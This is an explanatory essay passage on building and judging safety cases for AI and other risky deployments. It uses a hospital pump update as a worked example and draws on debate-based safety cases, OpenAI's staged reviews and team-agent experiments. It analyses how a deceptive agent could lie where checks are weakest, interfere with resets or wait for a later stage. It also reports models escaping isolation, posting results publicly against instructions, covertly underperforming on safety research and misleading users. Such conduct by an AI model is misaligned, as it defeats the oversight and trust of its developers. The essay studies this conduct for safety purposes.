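If each decision can lose at most 0.05 points and retraining takes 100 decisions, r × k is 5 points, which is small if the AI's work is worth thousands of points. The limit on total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions raise it only tenfold, and the limit on the average loss per decision falls by nine tenths. The standard proof doesn't cover neural networks, though Christiano expects them to behave similarly.

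Joint stakes affect the calculation of r. Christiano measures the loss from a decision starting from the situation in which the AI makes it, assuming the AI behaves well from then on. A false report about the alarms therefore loses 1 point. But once the group is relying on broken alarms, a false report about the dose limits loses another 99, so r is 99 and the setting isn't low-stakes. Someone who assessed each report as if the other were true would get an r of 1 and wrongly conclude that the setting was low-stakes.

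Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a safety argument on this setting and then ask how to move beyond that setting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. After a fixed time, such as 12 hours, it sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. They use the paper only if it passes all of several debates about whether it is true.

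The argument has four main claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases. Continued training keeps that share small during deployment. The setting can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake does as much harm as the agent could cause, then compare the likely number of mistakes with Z. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1 percent, so the agent makes one mistake per run on average. If sabotage takes 10 bad actions and mistakes are independent, the chance of enough mistakes in one run is about 1 in 9 million. If sabotage takes only two, that chance is 26 percent. Z is the size of the smallest cut set, so overlooking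 a dangerous pair of actions would invalidate the argument.

A deceptive agent's mistakes may not be independent, either. An agent that averages one mistake per run could make none in nine runs and ten in the tenth, and so succeed in a tenth of its runs. Mistakes could also accumulate from run to run. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to prevent this, but warn that the agent might interfere with the resets. Different runs might also work toward the same end without communicating, because the same underlying system produces them all.

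They acknowledge that the argument fails in high-stakes settings. The fourth claim is then false by definition. The third fails too, because retraining after a disaster is too late. They suggest two ways to extend it:

- Developers could have the agent propose many candidate actions and apply the debates and the retraining to those, before it carries any out. This might repair the third claim, but it would only partly repair the fourth.
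- The evidence for the first two claims might also support the others. A method for finding the situations in which a model behaves badly could produce training data that closely resembles real use. And if a model rarely makes mistakes, that may be a sign that it isn't seriously misaligned.

In support of the second idea, Buhl and colleagues say it is plausible that human judges make fewer errors when errors are more severe, so the remaining errors are unimportant. That is reasonable for claims whose importance is obvious, but much less reassuring for joint stakes, because a judge who sees two reports on different days, each apparently worth 1 point, has no reason to take special care over either. Buhl and colleagues are "far from confident" in these ideas and don't consider the whole argument strong with current techniques. They see more promise in using carefully contained AI systems for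 safety research, which could be low-stakes work with important results.

### Divided work that nobody answers for

Dividing the work can itself create a joint stake if each checker reviews only one part and nobody is responsible for the parts' combined effect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, using agents that had no harmful goals.

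In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers had made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose which one to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

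In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers, who each wrote one module and couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

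The researchers then changed how the team worked. They also had a model read the agents' records to check whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. The table gives averages across the models.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team in cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
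| Single agent | 24.1 | 84 percent |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5, not significant | 74 percent |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76 percent |
| Team with a shared safety document | 15.2 | 6 percent |
| Team with both a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 62 percent |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any module. The document seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious about its own module. Having agents review each other's modules didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

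A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave a similar ranking, but the models came in a different order. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task is therefore poor evidence that a model will have a small gap on another. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on this task. Because the two goals in each task conflicted, the scores partly measure which goal a team favored. The results are still good evidence that well-meaning agents can each finish their part without any of them looking at the whole.

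People do this too. In April 1999, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered one wrong constant in the guidance software. According to Leveson, several people each understood their own part of the process for producing such constants, but investigators could find nobody in charge of all of it. The independent checkers tested the constant in the design instead of the one loaded for the flight. Before the launch, an engineer noticed that the readings were wrong and left a voice mail, but nobody corrected the error.

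The hospital group might assign the dose limits to one engineer, the alarms to another and the nurses' response to a ward manager. Each could do careful work without asking what would happen if two of the claims were false. One named person should therefore be responsible for the fault tree and its cut sets, with access to every test result and the authority to stop the installation.

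## Deciding whether to rely on the conclusion

The hospital group now has to decide whether to install the update. Suppose it has reduced its case to twenty sub-claims and one combining step, all of which must be true. A computer has proved twelve of the sub-claims, and engineers have tested six on real pumps. The other two are judgments that nurses will respond to the new alarms and that they won't press the old sequence of buttons out of habit. Every item has passed its check, and the group has estimated the chance that each one is false anyway.

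| Items | Chance that each is false but passed | Combined chance, at most | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sub-claims proved by machine | 0.01 percent | 0.12 percent | 1 percent |
| 6 sub-claims tested on pumps | 0.5 percent | 3 percent | 27 percent |
| 2 sub-claims settled by judgment | 3 percent | 6 percent | 54 percent |
| The combining step | 2 percent | 2 percent | 18 percent |
| All 21 items | | 11.1 percent | |

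The 11.1 percent total is an upper limit, and the chance of at least one false item would be 10.6 percent if the errors were independent. Any one false item could lose the group the full 100 points, so installing the update on every pump has an expected loss of up to 11.1 points, or about $4.4 million. The two judgments and the combining step account for 72 percent of that.

Splitting the machine-checked claims further would barely lower the total, because together they contribute only 0.12 of its 11.12 points. If the group split each of the twelve, and each split added a combining step with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the new steps would add 1.2 points, more than the splitting could remove. Halving the doubt about the two judgments and the main combining step would lower the total by 4 points, or $1.6 million. If the mock-ward test cut the doubt about the alarm claim from 3 percent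 to 0.5 percent, the total would fall to 8.6 points.

### When the reviewer chooses where to lie

These estimates assume that errors are accidental. A deceptive reviewer would leave the proved claims alone and lie where the checks are weakest. Suppose the checks on the judgments and the combining step catch 70 percent of lies, while the tests on the pumps catch at least the 89 percent required for a 100-point claim. As before, the reviewer has 12 points of future business to lose, and a lie that passes every check is never discovered.

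| Stake | Average gain from lying | Average loss from being caught | Result for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 30 | 8.4 | 21.6 points ahead |
| 5 points | 1.5 | 8.4 | 6.9 points behind |

A deceptive reviewer therefore gains by lying if the group installs the update everywhere at once, but not if the lie can affect only 5 points. The reviewer breaks even when the lie can affect 28 points, or 560 pumps. If the group puts the chance that its reviewer is a deceiver at 1 in 20, the possibility of a lie raises the expected loss from a full installation by at most 1.5 points.

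### Updating 100 pumps first

The group could begin by updating 5 percent of its pumps. If the update is faulty and the fault shows up on those 100 pumps, the group loses 5 points instead of 100. The expected loss from honest errors then depends mostly on what share of faults the pilot would reveal. It falls from 11.1 points to 1.6 if the pilot would reveal 90 percent of them, but only to 5.8 if it would reveal half.

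A deceptive reviewer would prefer a fault that the pilot misses. If the pilot exposes the lie, the reviewer gains 5 points and loses 12. If the pilot misses it, the group updates the remaining pumps and the reviewer gains 100. With a 70 percent check beforehand, the pilot must expose the fault at least 67 percent of the time to make the lie unprofitable.

Real pumps have had faults that a small pilot could miss. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026) describes a pump that could display the wrong battery capacity after running on battery power for a long time. A ward that kept its pumps plugged in might never see this. According to MedTech Dive, the same recall covered a fault that could freeze the screen after a clinician entered a rate with two leading zeroes. Another pump, under certain conditions, might not warn clinicians who set a rate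 outside a "soft" limit, which they are allowed to override. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) attributes this to a change in the software's design.

Rare faults also take time to appear. If a fault affects each pump about once in 10,000 days, a pilot of 100 pumps has only a 26 percent chance of encountering it in 30 days. With all 2,000 pumps running the new version, the fault would occur about every five days. The 100-pump pilot would have to run for about 230 days to have a 90 percent chance of encountering it. A pilot of 500 pumps would need only 46 days, but would put 25 points at stake.

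Some faults appear only at scale. If 2,000 updated pumps overload the hospital network by requesting drug orders at the same moment, a pilot of 100 pumps will not reveal the problem, however long it lasts. The group could simulate that traffic on a test network before moving beyond the pilot.

### Options for claims that resist checking

The claim about the nurses' habits may never have a check as strong as a proof. The group can limit what depends on the claim, have someone else repeat the work, or decline to rely on it.

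Making the installation reversible limits the loss. Engineers could keep the old version ready on every pump and practice restoring it before the pilot begins, since it might not be able to read settings saved by the new one. This takes staff time, and running two versions at once creates a hazard for nurses who move between wards. But it helps to have unaffected pumps in reserve, because a hospital that had updated everything would have nothing to switch to if the new version had to be taken out of use. In a separate recall of the Ivenix pump, the manufacturer recommended correcting all the pumps before anyone continued to use them, according to the FDA's *Fresenius Kabi Issues Correction for Ivenix Large Volume Infusion Pump*.

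Restoring the old version stops further harm but can't undo an injury, and information is just as hard to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack but also posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited it.

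Repeating a weak check can strengthen it. If a second group of judges also catches 70 percent of lies, and the two groups' mistakes are independent, together they catch 91 percent, which is enough to deter a lie even with 100 points at stake. But if both groups miss the same 5 percent of lies, the combined rate falls to about 88 percent, just short of what is needed. A second check that caught 70 percent of the honest errors the first had missed would cut the contribution of the two judgments and the combining step from 8 points to 2.4.

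Good repetition takes skilled people and time. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers:

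- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four could be true of a model that causes harm through carelessness, so they don't establish that a model is safe. The other organizations have mostly different tasks, so one assessor may have little chance to catch another's mistake. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

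Declining to install the update avoids its faults but leaves the faults of the old version in place. Suppose one of those faults loses the group an average of 0.5 points a month, and the manufacturer will release another version in a year. The table combines that loss with the expected loss from honest errors in the update, assuming the pilot takes one month and repeating the three weak checks takes two months.

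| Choice | Total if a pilot reveals 90 percent of faults | If it reveals half | If it reveals none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every pump now | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Run a pilot, then update the rest | 2.1 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Repeat the weak checks, then update every pump | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Repeat the weak checks, then run a pilot | 2.3 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Keep the old version for a year | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

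The totals don't include staff time or the loss from going without the update if a check or pilot finds a fault. Including that loss would add less than 0.6 points to any row.

Based on these numbers, the group shouldn't update every pump now. If it is unsure how much a pilot will reveal, the best choice is to repeat the weak checks and then run the pilot. This is only 0.2 points worse than the pilot alone when the pilot is very good, but almost 2 points better when the pilot reveals half the faults. It also offers some protection against a deceiver that has picked a fault the pilot will miss. If the group can't design a pilot likely to expose the faults it fears, it should keep the old version and wait.

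A larger monthly loss from the old fault could reverse this. At 2 points a month, keeping the old version for a year would lose 24 points, more than twice the expected loss from updating everything immediately.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages for deciding how far to rely on its own models: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be confident in the model's behavior. Later stages give the model more access and depend more on that behavior.

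| Stage | What the model can reach | What the stage can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet | Cheating on tests and attempts to break out | Behavior in real work, or when the model does not suspect a test |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Failures during long, practical tasks | Rare requests and deliberate misuse by outsiders |
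| Release | Whatever users connect it to | Unusual faults and misuse across several accounts | Harm that looks like ordinary work |

According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI tests a model before staff can use it outside the isolated environment, checking whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Some tests recreate past work sessions with the company's coding assistant. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, reviews the warnings that monitors raised during staff use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

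Staff use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. The model that posted its results on GitHub could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI found that its usual tests had not caught some of the resulting failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

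That is good evidence for starting with a small group of users, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that gradual deployment works only if developers use it to find the underlying problem instead of patching each new symptom. The hospital group should likewise look for the cause of any fault in its pilot. If a pump freezes in a way that the engineers' tests should have caught, the group should also raise its 0.5 percent estimate for the other tested claims.

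Early stages can be high-stakes. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler comparing the incident to a new airplane crashing on bystanders during a test flight.

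How much harm a stage can do depends partly on how quickly someone can stop it. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

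OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face break-in through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the break-in when it expanded the monitoring, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar failures.

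Some questions also remain open after a model is released. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated September 3. In November, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse on programming tasks when they were presented as safety research. It completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist, compared with 16 percent when similar tasks were presented as work on capabilities. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged this behavior in most of the work sessions where researchers first noticed it. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes Marcus Williams as saying there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

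A model that can tell when it is being tested is a harder problem for any staged procedure. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of this ability in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Each review gives the model more access, so a deceptive model could wait for the stage where it has most to gain, as the enemy does in Sobel's model.

### The price of caution and who decides

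As a precaution after the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security significantly delayed research and that monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

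In September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that in tests the model was too willing to mislead users about its actions and to go beyond what they had asked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a replacement nearly two months after scrapping the original.

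OpenAI is also trying to put its reasons for proceeding into a form others can examine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines don't cover staff use or release, when a model has the most access.

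OpenAI still makes the final decision, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the decision on GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A company that loses sales by waiting has a reason to read doubtful evidence favorably.

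The hospital group has a similar conflict if the manager who promised to finish the update by the end of the year also decides whether the pilot has passed. Before engineers update the first pump, the group can reduce the problem by writing down the conditions for stopping, such as a single alarm that fails to sound. Someone who didn't make that promise should decide whether the pilot has met those conditions.
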